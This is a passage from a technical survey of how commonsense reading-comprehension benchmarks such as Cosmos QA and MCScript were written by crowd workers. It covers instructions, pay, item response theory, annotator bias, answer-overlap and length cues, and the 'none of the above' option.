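A worker can write a question of the right type and still ask about something the text states. MCScript was an early attempt to prevent this. It tests *script knowledge*, or knowledge of how everyday activities usually go, such as that people pay for a meal in a restaurant. Ostermann and colleagues tried three ways of collecting questions in pilot studies. In the first, workers saw the text, and too many of their questions and answers repeated its wording. In the second, they took questions about one text and attached them to another text about the same activity. More of these questions needed inference, but most made no sense with the new text. In the third, workers saw only the name of an activity, such as eating in a restaurant.

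Ostermann and colleagues chose the third method. They asked workers to imagine that they had told a child a story about the activity and wanted to test whether the child had understood it. Each worker wrote 15 questions: three about time, three about people or details, three about how or why something happened, and six of any kind. The researchers then paired each text with 15 random questions about its activity, and other workers decided which were answerable. Nearly half of the questions on which these workers agreed turned out to be unanswerable or unsuitable for the text, and only 27.4% of the remaining questions needed common sense.

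The larger problem was that the questions were too general. If a question is where the characters washed their hair or where they made scrambled eggs, the answer is nearly always "in the shower" or "on the stove", whatever the text. A simple classifier using only surface features, such as which words appeared in the text, question and options, could learn these standard answers from the training questions. Ostermann and colleagues later examined 50 questions that the classifier got wrong and found that script knowledge was only marginally relevant to more than 90% of them. One was whether planting a tree would have been easier with help. This is a counterfactual, but a reader can answer it without the text or any knowledge of how people plant trees.

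For MCScript2.0, they let writers see the text and afterwards hid the part that the questions were about:

1. They picked roughly every fourth sentence of a text as a target, skipping any that were too long or had too little content.
2. A program extracted phrases from each target sentence. Some workers wrote a question about each noun phrase, and others wrote a question about time for each verb phrase. In pilot studies, workers who could ask anything about the sentence had often written questions that were too general or made no sense.
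3. The researchers removed the target sentences and gave the remaining text to five new workers. These workers decided whether each question was answerable, and if so, whether the answer was in the text or needed script knowledge. They then wrote a correct and an incorrect answer.

In one text, the narrator sets a table for 13 or 14 guests. The sentence about bringing the plates and silverware to the table is hidden, and the question is when this happened. The remaining text describes the narrator counting the silverware and setting each place, so a reader can infer that the narrator brought the plates and silverware over after the counting.

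An answer may be unstated only because someone removed the sentence that gave it, as can also happen with the shortened blog posts in Cosmos QA. Ostermann and colleagues, however, checked whether people could still work out the answer from the remaining text, and discarded the question if too few could. Huang and colleagues also had other workers check their questions, but the question writers had never seen the missing text, so their questions were not specifically about it.

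The share of questions that needed script knowledge rose to 50%. On these questions, the accuracy of TriAN, a model that uses facts from ConceptNet, fell from 79% in MCScript to 67% in MCScript2.0, while its accuracy on questions with answers in the text fell only from 81% to 78%. However, Ostermann and colleagues had also started using a model to choose difficult distractors, and they attribute about two thirds of the overall eight-point drop in accuracy to that change, so the new way of collecting questions accounts for less than three points. The method was good at producing questions that need common sense, but it made them only slightly harder. Because it restricted writers to questions about participants and time, it is of little use for a benchmark about motives or counterfactuals.

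### Deciding what a reader should understand

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) object to choosing questions because they seem difficult. They compare this to a sprinter training with whatever gym exercises look hard, and they name Cosmos QA among the datasets that use a demanding kind of reasoning to make questions harder. In their view, benchmark designers should first set out what a reader needs to understand about a text and then test all of it. Otherwise a high score gives little assurance that a system has understood the text well enough to be useful. When people can write whatever questions they like, they leave out what seems obvious to them, even if it is essential.

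For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose four groups of questions, based on psychological research into what readers pay attention to:

- **Spatial:** where people and things are, and where events happen.
- **Temporal:** what happens, and in what order.
- **Causal:** how events and states lead to other events and states.
- **Motivational:** how beliefs, desires and emotions lead people to act.

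In one example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain, barks and runs back in. A full account of the story would include where Rover is at each point and that it is still raining at the end, but few people would think to ask about either. Cosmos QA's categories cover causes and motives well, and the order of events to some extent, but none covers where things are.

The number of questions per passage also matters. Cosmos QA has about 1.6, which can test only a small part of what a reader understands, while QuAIL has 18. For a pilot test, Dunietz and colleagues wrote 201 questions about just two stories from RACE, mostly in pairs that asked for the same information in different ways. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had scored 81.75% on RACE but scored only 37% on these questions. Two colleagues of the researchers averaged 96%. When a pair counted as correct only if both answers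 were right, XLNet's score fell to 20% and the human average fell to 93%.

This is weak evidence that the content of the questions made the difference. Two stories are a very small sample. The distractors also included small changes to the correct answer and words from the relevant part of the passage, which could have made questions about any subject harder. XLNet is also far weaker than current models. The drop for pairs is more informative because it shows that many of XLNet's correct answers depended on the question's wording.

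The argument about coverage seems right, and it doesn't depend on XLNet's scores. A benchmark whose writers choose the questions can show that a system answers the kinds of question people like to ask, but that is narrower than showing that it understands a story. Full coverage takes a lot of work, though, because Dunietz and colleagues want trained annotators to write out everything a reader should understand before anyone writes a question. In a small trial with five annotators and 12 stories, the annotators relied on similar causal claims but organised them differently and sometimes left out obvious steps. QuAIL covers less but is a reasonable compromise, since ordinary workers can fill in a fixed form.

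Cosmos QA may test counterfactual thinking more often than its 4.4% share of counterfactual questions suggests. Dunietz and colleagues interpret a "why" question as a request to explain why one thing happened *rather than* another. To explain why Rover ran inside, a reader has to compare what happened with an alternative in which he stayed out and got wet. On this view, explaining why the blogger has a headache requires the same comparison as working out what would have happened without the chat. But a model can pick out a likely cause simply because late nights and headaches often occur together in text. Explicit counterfactual questions make that shortcut less useful, which is a good reason to require some.

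### Whether categories make questions harder

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that categories affect difficulty. It reports a randomised trial of ways to train and instruct writers, in which no group had to write particular types of question, and compares the resulting items with those of Cosmos QA and QuAIL.

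They used *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each item from the answers of many test-takers. If a large number of models answer the same items, the method can estimate the ability of each model and the properties of each item together. Nangia and colleagues used a version in which the probability that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

*p* = *γ<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *γ<sub>j</sub>*) / (1 + e<sup>−*α<sub>j</sub>*(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>)

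Here *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the item's difficulty. The guessing parameter, *γ*, is the probability that a very weak model gets the item right. The discrimination parameter, *α*, determines how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. Suppose an item has *γ* = 0.25, *α* = 1 and *β* = 1. A model has a 34% chance of answering correctly if its ability is −1, a 62.5% chance if its ability is 1, and a 91% chance if its ability is 3.

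Nangia and colleagues tested the items on 18 language models, each saved at five stages of training on RACE, which gave 90 sets of answers. Of the groups in the trial, writers who had received training and feedback from experts produced the hardest items, but these were still significantly easier for the models than the items in Cosmos QA and QuAIL. Nangia and colleagues conclude that slightly constraining what writers ask about can make questions harder.

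They point out that the passages also differed. Cosmos QA and QuAIL both use blogs and personal stories, while the passages in the trial came from a collection of American English that included telephone conversations, letters and government documents. Sugawara and colleagues later found that the source of the passages usually made little difference to difficulty. But the gap between people and models was largest on simple stories, so the passages could still explain part of the result.

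Training on RACE is another possible explanation, since models that have learned from exam questions may do badly on Cosmos QA simply because its items look different. Huang and colleagues found that BERT scored 42.5% on Cosmos QA after training on RACE and 67.1% after training on Cosmos QA's own questions. Faulty items could also have contributed, because an item with a wrong gold answer looks very difficult under item response theory.

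A second comparison, *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021), avoids the problem with RACE by training the same 18 models separately on each of 29 datasets. Cosmos QA still consisted mostly of hard items, and QuAIL was among the datasets with the most difficult ones. RoBERTa scored 79.4% on Cosmos QA and 73.3% on QuAIL. These items were hard for the models of 2021 even after suitable training, but the datasets differed in too many ways to show that the question categories made the items hard.

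The same study also suggests that constraining writers does not always make questions harder. Its "MCScript" items were mostly easy, and RoBERTa scored 92.8% on them. Vania and colleagues probably used MCScript2.0, since the question counts they list match that version. The writers of MCScript2.0 had to ask about particular phrases, a much tighter constraint than Cosmos QA's optional categories, yet their questions were easier for a model trained on similar ones.

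## Instructing, selecting and training the writers

### Three minutes per passage

The suggested categories were one part of a task that workers had to finish quickly. For each passage, a Cosmos QA worker wrote one or two questions, each with three incorrect answers and up to two correct ones. If a question had two correct answers, Huang and colleagues made two items from it, each pairing one correct answer with the same three distractors. A worker could therefore produce up to four items from one passage.

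Workers earned $0.70 per passage, which Huang and colleagues put at about $14.80 an hour, so the average worker evidently spent about 170 seconds on a passage.

That left workers very little time to think. Reading 70 words takes about 20 seconds. At the dataset's average lengths, a question with one correct answer and three incorrect ones has about 43 words, which take around 65 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. A worker who wrote one such question had about 85 seconds left to think, and a worker who wrote two had about 20. Two questions with two correct answers each would have taken more than 170 seconds even without any thinking. People type at different speeds and the hourly figure is only an average, but most workers probably used the first inference that occurred to them. That is often good enough for a question about why someone did something, but workers had little time to work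 out a counterfactual or check that none of the three distractors could also be true.

In their later trial of ways to collect hard questions, Nangia and colleagues estimated that a worker needs 12 to 15 minutes to read a passage closely and write two challenging questions. They paid $3.50 for this, or $14 to $17.50 an hour. The hourly rate was about the same as for Cosmos QA, but workers had four or five times as long per passage. At $3.50 per passage, writing Cosmos QA would have cost about $76,600 instead of $15,300. The extra time doesn't guarantee harder questions, though, since Cosmos QA's items were harder for models than any from the trial.

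Huang and colleagues admitted only workers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had completed more than 5,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk with an approval rate of at least 99%. They also set a qualification task, but the paper doesn't describe it. An approval rate is the share of a worker's past work that employers accepted, and much of that work is simple labelling. A high rate suggests that a worker is reliable, but it is weak evidence that they can write a good question.

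### What the instructions asked for

The Cosmos QA paper only summarises the instructions given to workers, but a version of them appears in *NATURAL-INSTRUCTIONS* (2021). For that dataset, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues collected the instructions for Cosmos QA and several other crowdsourced datasets to find out whether language models could follow them. They divided the Cosmos QA task into four parts: deciding whether a passage is inappropriate, writing a question, writing a correct answer, and writing incorrect answers. They also removed repetition and added examples to some of the instructions, and they call the conversion "lossy". Their wording is therefore close to what workers saw but may not be identical.

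The fullest text of the question-writing part is in a companion paper by Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language*. It asks for common-sense questions, especially ones that are "LONG, INTERESTING, and COMPLEX", and gives the goal as questions that are "easy for humans and hard for AI machines". After the four suggested categories, it asks writers to add variety and complexity. It then forbids four kinds of question:

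- questions that someone could answer without looking at the passage
- questions whose correct answer someone could copy directly from the passage
- questions that need very specialised knowledge
- questions that are too simple or too short

The first two rules match the two conditions that Huang and colleagues set for the dataset, and a careful worker could check a question against both. The other requests are harder to follow. Workers had no way to check which questions would be hard for an AI system, whereas the instructions for some other datasets in the collection told workers that a model would try to answer each question. Whether a question is "interesting" is a matter of taste. Length is easy to judge but has little to do with inference, and workers seem to have mostly ignored that request, since the finished questions average fewer than 11 words. The instructions describe questions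 that take some thought, but the pay covered less than three minutes of work.

### Copying the examples

Instructions usually include a few sample questions, and workers may copy their form. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call this *instruction bias*. They identified the most common wording pattern in the sample questions for each of 14 datasets, then counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of a dataset's sample questions and about 60% of the questions that workers wrote.

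Seven of the eight examples in the Cosmos QA instructions (87.5%) began with "What" and an auxiliary verb, as in "What may" or "What is". So did 45.1% of the training questions and 38.4% of the test questions.

The share of Cosmos QA questions that begin with "What" and an auxiliary verb is weak evidence that the examples influenced the writers, because this is one of the most common ways to begin a question in English. In MultiRC, another reading comprehension dataset, only one of the seven examples began this way, yet 38.4% of the training questions and 41.5% of the test questions did. Those shares are close to Cosmos QA's, even though the two datasets' examples were very different. Cosmos QA's four category prompts also began with "What may", so workers could have picked up the wording from them. The pattern doesn't help a model identify the correct option, so at worst it makes the questions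 less varied.

Other datasets give better evidence of copying. MC-TACO tests common sense about time, and all three of its example questions about the duration of events began with "How long". So did 87.6% of the duration questions in its test set, although a writer could just as well ask "For how much time" or "What is the duration". Parmar and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions from the instructions for MC-TACO and for Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a word refers to. The table gives the share of the students' questions that followed the main pattern.

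| Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" (MC-TACO) | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" (Quoref) | 32% | 8% |

The students also used ten different patterns for MC-TACO when they saw no examples, compared with four when they saw some. There were only ten students, and they were specialists rather than paid workers, but the effect is large and in the same direction for both datasets.

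To measure the effect on models, Parmar and colleagues took seven of the 14 datasets, not including Cosmos QA, and split each into questions with and without the main pattern. When they trained smaller models only on questions with the pattern, the average F1 score was 55.9 on test questions that had the pattern and 42.2 on those that didn't. After training on all the questions, the scores were 56.4 and 52.4. For larger models trained on all the questions, the difference was only 1.4 points. Much stronger models now exist, so the repetition probably has little effect on their scores. It still narrows what a benchmark tests, because a dataset full of "How long" questions covers only part of what people know about time.

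Adding more examples isn't enough to prevent copying. Quoref had 11 examples and ClariQ, a dataset of clarifying questions, had 18. In both, the main pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend making the examples more varied, for instance by showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of good questions. They also recommend counting common wordings during collection, while there is still time to change the instructions.

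### A randomised trial of four methods

Most dataset builders test their instructions in small pilots and publish little about what they learned. Nangia and colleagues instead assigned workers at random to four groups and collected about 1,500 questions from each. In every group, the task was to read a passage and write two questions with four options each. Workers needed an approval rate of 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks.

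The baseline group did only the writing task. The justification group also wrote one to three sentences about each question, explaining how to reach the correct answer and what made the question challenging, and earned an extra $0.50 per passage. The idea was that explaining a question would make writers notice its weaknesses.

The other two groups went through training:

1. Workers took two quizzes in which they compared pairs of questions and chose the one that was less ambiguous, more difficult or more creative, or had better distractors. They received immediate feedback on the first quiz, and the second served as a test.
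2. They wrote four questions on two passages, and three experts graded them. The top 60% of workers continued.
3. They wrote questions in three small rounds. After each round they received their scores for difficulty and creativity compared with the average, the share of their questions that were ambiguous or had good distractors, and their best and worst questions. The top 80% continued, with a bonus of $5, $7 or $10.
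4. Those who remained wrote the questions for the final dataset.

In the expert-feedback group, three researchers graded at least four questions per worker in every round. This took about 30 minutes of expert time per worker. In the crowd-feedback group, experts graded only the tutorial and the first round. They then promoted the top 20% of workers to grade every question in the second and third rounds, and each question received five grades.

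Afterwards, ten other workers answered each of 500 random questions from each group. Four of these answers and the writer's own determined the gold answer by majority vote, and the other six were used to measure human accuracy. Nangia and colleagues put most weight on the questions with unanimous agreement, because a question that people disagree on may be faulty rather than difficult. The table shows the gap between human and model accuracy on the unanimous questions, in percentage points, for RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The last column shows the accuracy of a RoBERTa model given the passage and the options but not the question.

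| Group | Cost per question | Unanimous questions | Gap, RoBERTa | Gap, UnifiedQA | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 340 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 69.9% |
| Justification | $2.00 | 307 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 57.9% |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 277 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 57.7% |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 271 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 52.0% |

Justifications didn't make the questions harder. Nangia and colleagues read a random sample of 100 and found that 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. Nearly all of these were trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were usually much better and gave specific reasons. The trial therefore shows that justifications don't help when workers can submit anything, but rejecting trivial ones might change the result. Approval rates were also a poor filter, because every one of these workers had a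 rate of at least 98%.

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. The advantage over the baseline is probably real, because RoBERTa was also 7.5 points less accurate on the full expert-feedback dataset than on the full baseline dataset (81.3% against 88.8%). However, trained writers also produced more questions that people disagreed about. People agreed unanimously on 71% of the sampled baseline questions but only 58% of the expert-feedback ones. When the disputed questions are included, UnifiedQA's gap is no larger for the expert-feedback group (3.0 points) than for the baseline (3.3 points). Training is therefore most useful to researchers who can have several people check every question and can discard the disputed ones.

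The comparison between expert and crowd feedback is less certain. Each model had almost the same accuracy on the two full datasets. Each group had fewer than 280 unanimous questions, so RoBERTa's difference of 4.2 points on them could be due to chance, though UnifiedQA's difference of 5.3 points is less likely to be. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the workers did (Krippendorff's α was 0.65 for experts and 0.33 for workers), and a worker can't learn much from grades that depend on who gave them. In the crowd-feedback group, the largest increase in difficulty came after the first round, the only one of the three that experts graded.

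Crowd feedback was also more expensive, at $5.00 per question compared with $4.23 for expert feedback, even with the experts' time included. This was because the promoted workers earned $0.50 for every question they graded and each question needed five grades. Crowd feedback seems worth choosing only if a project has so many writers that experts can't grade even a few questions from each.

The trial doesn't show how much the writers learned from the training. The two trained groups lost their weakest writers after every round, and only 20% of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round. Those in the expert-feedback group who did had spent six or seven hours in training and earned about $120 for it. Their questions may have been harder because they had learned something, because they were better writers from the start, or because only the most motivated people stayed.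 Researchers would need to know which if they wanted a cheaper version of the procedure rather than the whole of it.

The trained writers asked more "why" questions and fewer "who" or "when" questions than the baseline group, even without instructions about question types, which is encouraging for tests of inference. Answer options averaged 9.1 words in the expert-feedback group and 3.7 in the baseline group, where many answers were one or two words copied from the passage. But 15% of the expert-feedback group's questions were generic, such as asking which of several statements is true, compared with 3% in the baseline group.

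The results without the question also favour training. With the full input, a model scored 87.9% on the baseline questions and 82.8% on those from the expert-feedback group. Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 18 points for the baseline group and 31 for the expert-feedback group, so the model relied more on the question when trained writers had written it. However, when the passage was hidden, accuracy was 41.9% for the baseline group and 42.8% for the expert-feedback group, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Training did not make the questions depend more on the passage, and such dependence is one of the main requirements for a test of contextual inference.

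Nangia and colleagues also checked whether a worker's second question about a passage was harder than the first, since the worker would already have used the most obvious question. Question order made no difference in the baseline group, and in the two trained groups models scored only about one point lower on the second question. Asking each worker for two questions per passage, as Cosmos QA also did, saves reading time but does little to make the questions harder.

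### When a few people write most of the questions

Training costs less per question when each trained writer produces more questions. In the trial, expert feedback added about $2 to the cost of each question, or roughly $3,200 in total. After training, each new question cost $1.75, the same as in the baseline group. If the same 30 writers had gone on to write 35,588 questions, the size of Cosmos QA, the training would have added about nine cents to each. But each writer would have had to produce nearly 1,200 questions, and a model can learn the habits of people who write that much.

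In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for what they call *annotator bias* in three datasets that recorded who wrote each example. If a writer tends to use certain phrases in correct answers, for example, a model trained on that writer's questions can use the phrases to choose the right option. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of the questions. CommonsenseQA had 132 writers. MNLI had 380 and is far larger, with about 400,000 pairs of sentences that a model has to classify as consistent, contradictory or neither.

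Geva and colleagues first gave BERT each writer's identification number along with the question. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that increase could be due to chance. BERT could often identify the writer without the number. When trained to recognise the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, it had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. Its scores for MNLI's writers were below 0.5.

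In their most important test, Geva and colleagues held back all the questions from a group of five writers, trained BERT on everyone else's, and compared its accuracy on the held-back questions with its accuracy on a random sample of the same size. They did this for five groups in each dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for every group, by between 12 and 23 points. Each group had at most about 130 questions, so the exact figures are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain large drops in all five. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

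A drop could also mean that the new writers asked harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers and moved 10% to 30% of each one's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few examples shouldn't help that much if the questions were only harder. For MNLI the change was small, perhaps because it has so many examples and its writers divided the work more evenly.

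Geva and colleagues recommend that the people who write the test questions write none of the training questions. Huang and colleagues split Cosmos QA, published in the same year, differently. They identified the workers who were best at writing questions and answers, although they don't say how, and drew 7,000 test items and 3,000 development items at random from those workers' output. Everything else went into the training set, including any remaining items by the same workers.

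Choosing the best writers for the test set is useful because a faulty test item can make every model's score wrong, while a faulty training item does little harm among 25,588 others. The choice also made the test set somewhat different from the training set, with answers about a fifth longer and fewer questions that begin with "What" and an auxiliary verb. But if the best writers also wrote much of the training set, a model could learn their habits there and score higher on the test than it would on questions from new writers.

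Nobody can tell how large this effect was without knowing who wrote each item. Geva and colleagues did not test Cosmos QA, and the problem they found ranged from serious in OpenBookQA to slight in MNLI. Cosmos QA is between the two in number of items, but much closer to OpenBookQA. Huang and colleagues could have kept both benefits by choosing the best writers and then leaving all of their remaining items out of the training set, though they would have lost some good training data. The overlap matters a great deal for the fine-tuned models of 2019 to 2022, whose scores made up most of the early results, but not for models that never trained on Cosmos QA.

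### Workers who use language models

A language model would have been little help to the workers who wrote Cosmos QA, since GPT-3 still struggled with the task two years later. When Mishra and colleagues gave it the full question-writing instructions and a passage about someone who had paid for shoes that hadn't arrived, the model asked, "What is the correct order of events?" It did better when they replaced the instructions with a list of phrases to use, such as "what may happen" and "why might", producing the question "What may happen if my shoes never show up?"

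Current language models can follow the full instructions, so a worker can paste in a passage and receive a finished item within seconds. A worker paid $0.70 per passage who spends 30 seconds on each instead of 170 earns $84 an hour instead of $14.80. Paying more per passage wouldn't remove this incentive, because it would also increase the gain from using a model. The share of workers who use models probably varies with the platform, the task and the pay, so researchers would have to estimate it for each new collection.

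Several of the safeguards above would then become less useful. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, careless workers were easy to spot because their justifications were repetitive and often in poor English. A model can write a fluent and specific justification for any question, including a bad one. Using different writers for the training and test questions would also help less, since two people who use the same model may submit work in the same style. Copying from the examples could get worse as well. When Mishra and colleagues removed parts of the instructions for three other writing and answering tasks, GPT-3's results dropped most when the good examples were missing, which suggests that it relied on imitating them.

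The gold answers in a commonsense benchmark are supposed to record what people find plausible. If a model wrote both the question and the correct answer, a high score partly measures agreement between models. Having people answer the items afterwards helps only if they don't use models themselves.

Expert grading should hold up better than the other safeguards because experts judge the finished question, whoever wrote it. But it can't establish that the writer was a person. Researchers could check by giving the same passages and instructions to several popular models and comparing the results with the workers' questions. Two people often ask the same obvious question about a short passage, so a single match would prove little, but a worker whose questions repeatedly matched a model's would deserve a closer look. Researchers who need to be certain would have to watch people write, for example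 in a supervised session, which costs far more than a task on Mechanical Turk and limits how many questions they can collect.

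## Writing the right answer and the wrong ones

Cosmos QA workers wrote both the questions and the answers. Huang and colleagues advised them to use few words from the passage in the correct answer, use as many as possible in the incorrect ones, and keep all the answers similar in length and style.

The advice guards against *annotation artifacts*, regularities in how people write items that reveal the gold answer without the intended reasoning. Implausible distractors cause a similar problem. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) examined Cosmos QA and other datasets and found that models could answer some items confidently without the passage, partly because the distractors were poor.

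### Words shared with the passage

An option's *lexical overlap* is the number or share of its words that also occur in the passage. Picking the option with the most overlap can work as a shortcut, because correct answers in reading tests often repeat the text. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on exam items that two shortcuts could solve equally well. One was to choose the option with the most overlap, and the other was to choose the option containing a word associated with correct answers. The models relied on the first shortcut early in training and on the second by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that such models can compare words from the start, but need hundreds of training steps to learn which words are associated with correct answers in a particular dataset.

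The cupboard item in Cosmos QA illustrates the advice. It asks why a blogger who gets boxes of food from Dustin's parents decided to clean the kitchen cupboards. The table lists the words in each option that also occur in the passage, leaving out words such as "and" or "to".

| Option | Shared content words | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The blogger was tired of having food in the house | food | 1 |
| More food was coming and needed room (gold answer) | food | 1 |
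| The blogger and Dustin split up, and his old stuff had to go | Dustin, old, stuff | 3 |
| None of the above | – | 0 |

Commonsense-RC, a model from before BERT, chose the option about splitting up with Dustin. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overlap, which is plausible for this item. But overlap can't fully explain how the model chooses answers, since it scored 48.2% on the test set, nearly twice what guessing would give. BERT chose the first option, which isn't absurd for someone who complains of being given food "like we're refugees". Making a distractor more appealing also makes it harder to be sure that it's wrong.

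Across Cosmos QA, matching words doesn't help. A *sliding window* baseline, which compares each option with successive stretches of the passage and picks the best match, scored 24.9% on the test set, about the same as guessing. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) reports 33.9% for the same method on RACE. On *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), picking the option with the largest share of words in common with the text scored 26.6%, but its articles average more than 5,000 tokens, and a text that long contains most ordinary words anyway.

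But if writers always followed the advice, the gold answer would be the option with the *fewest* words from the passage, and a model could learn to pick that option. Five of the items that Huang and colleagues print suggest that this could happen. In the items about the help with dressing, the daycare and the headache, the gold answer shares no content words with the passage, and each of the two distractors that workers wrote shares one. In the cupboard item, the gold answer ties for the fewest. It has the most only in the item about the hospital patient ("woman", "elevator", "top" and "floor"). A reader who ignored "none of the above", picked the option with the least overlap and guessed between ties would get 3.5 of the five right on average, compared with 1.7 from guessing alone.

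Five illustrations can't establish a rate, and evidence from the whole dataset suggests the cue is weaker. If the gold answer always had the least overlap, the sliding window would score close to zero. In *Possible Stories*, Ashida and Sugawara (2022) fine-tuned a large DeBERTa model on Cosmos QA without the questions. It scored 57.2% with only the options and 59.4% when the passage was added. A model can't use overlap in either direction without the passage, so a strong cue should have added more than two points. However, when Huang and colleagues did the same with BERT, the passage added 24 points. Some of that gain could come from overlap, but the passage's meaning also helps a model choose an answer, even without the question.

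A benchmark builder could easily measure how often the option that overlaps least with the passage is correct. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* describes several rules for testing options without a model, one of which picks the option that shares the most words and word pairs with the question. The builder could change this rule to pick the option that shares the fewest with the passage.

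It would be better to tell workers to vary the overlap, so that the correct answer sometimes shares the most words with the passage, sometimes the fewest, and often neither. Choosing the answer with the most or fewest shared words would then give no advantage on the test. Workers can't easily maintain this balance across thousands of items by themselves, but a program can count shared words as they type and prompt them to make changes.

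### Length and style

In Cosmos QA, correct answers average 8.5 tokens and incorrect ones 8.0. Length becomes a cue to the correct answer when a writer adds details and qualifications to make that answer precisely true but takes less care over the others. This evidently happened in QuAIL, where picking the longest option beat random guessing.

Average lengths are a poor check for length bias, because a test-taker benefits from how often the longest option is correct. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports both measures. Its correct answers averaged 86.6 characters and its distractors 69.8, a difference of about three words. Yet the correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of the questions, when chance would give about 25%. Lengthening 136 distractors only reduced this to 43.2%. The paper points out that picking the longest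 option would now fail more often than it succeeds, but that is still better than random guessing, which fails 75% of the time. The paper also argues that the bias helps all models equally, which seems doubtful, because some models may have learned to use length more than others.

Single words can also give the answer away. In FormationEval, absolute words such as "always" appeared 49 times in distractors and never in a correct answer, while cautious words such as "may" appeared 13 times in correct answers and never in a distractor. Careful writers hedge the correct answer to make sure it is true. The advice to keep the options similar in style is sensible but too vague to stop writers from doing this without noticing.

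The rules in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* also include picking the longest option, the shortest, the odd one out, or the one most like the rest. To find the odd one out, a program compares every two options, dividing the number of words and word pairs they share by the number that occur in either. The option with the lowest average score is the odd one out. If two options tie and one of them is correct, the rule earns half a point. These checks need almost no computation, so builders could run them after each batch and tell writers if their correct answers are usually the longest.

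### "None of the above"

Most Cosmos QA items include "none of the above", an option that no worker wrote. After other workers had checked the items, Huang and colleagues set aside 2,369 that seemed too easy. For each of these, at least two checkers had picked the intended answer, but at least one had said that it needed no common sense or could be found without the passage. Huang and colleagues replaced the intended answer in these items with "none of the above", which became the correct option.

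If the phrase had appeared only in these items, it would always have been correct. Huang and colleagues therefore also put it into a random 70% of the 33,219 good items, or about 23,250, in place of the weakest distractor. They found the weakest one with three fine-tuned versions of BERT, which scored how well an answer *A* followed from the passage *P* and the question *Q* together, from the passage alone, and from the question alone. The distractor they removed was

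*A*′ = arg min<sub>*A*</sub> [BERT(*A* | *P*, *Q*) + BERT(*A* | *P*) + BERT(*A* | *Q*)]

which means the one with the lowest total. If the totals for an item's three distractors were 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, for example, "none of the above" would take the place of the third.

The phrase also makes guessing easier, because it is correct in only 2,369 of the about 25,620 items where it appears, or 9%. A test-taker who always rules it out has three options left, and one of them is correct 91% of the time. Guessing then succeeds on about 30% of these items instead of 25%, and on about 29% of the whole dataset. To avoid this, the phrase should be wrong three times as often as it is right, which would have meant adding it to about 7,100 of the good items, or 21% of them instead of 70%.

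A fine-tuned model can learn this pattern from the training items. Ashida and Sugawara list the phrase among the strongest indicators in Cosmos QA's options. Shinoda and colleagues found that "above" was one of the words most strongly associated with *correct* options in RACE, presumably because exam writers tend to include "all of the above" when it is the answer. A model trained on RACE would therefore learn an association that is wrong for Cosmos QA.

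The phrase also affects how to interpret two of the figures above. It shares almost no words with any passage, so a word-matching method should hardly ever choose it. If overlap had nothing to do with correctness, such a method would score about 28% on the test set. The sliding window scores slightly lower, at 24.9%, which suggests a weak reverse cue. The phrase is also only five words long and is a distractor about ten times as often as it is the gold answer. If the published average lengths include it, the right and wrong answers that workers wrote are probably about equally long, with both averaging between 8.5 and 8.9 tokens.

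People who write exams have long disagreed about whether to use "none of the above" at all, a dispute that Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) summarise in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. The main objection is that a student can choose the phrase correctly by rejecting the other options, without knowing the right answer. Questions also become harder when the phrase is correct. In one study by DiBattista and colleagues, average scores fell from 0.614 to 0.418. But Rich and Johanson found that a test using the option was about as reliable as one without it, and about as good at separating strong students from weak ones. In their test, however, the phrase was correct half the time it appeared.

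Commonsense questions raise a more basic objection to "none of the above". Tam and colleagues considered the phrase suitable only for questions with a single exact answer. Their example of an unsuitable question asks what to call an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure. If "a fetus" is not among the options, "an embryo" is close enough to tempt someone who knows the subject well. Cosmos QA's checkers had to pick the *most plausible* answer. When the correct answer is removed, one of the remaining options is still the most plausible, however weak, so a model that picks it has arguably answered the question as asked.

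Huang and colleagues' best model did struggle with these items, which made up only 8.7% of the development set but 14 of the 100 errors that the researchers examined. This implies that the model got about half of these items wrong, compared with 30% of the others, though the estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of 100 errors.

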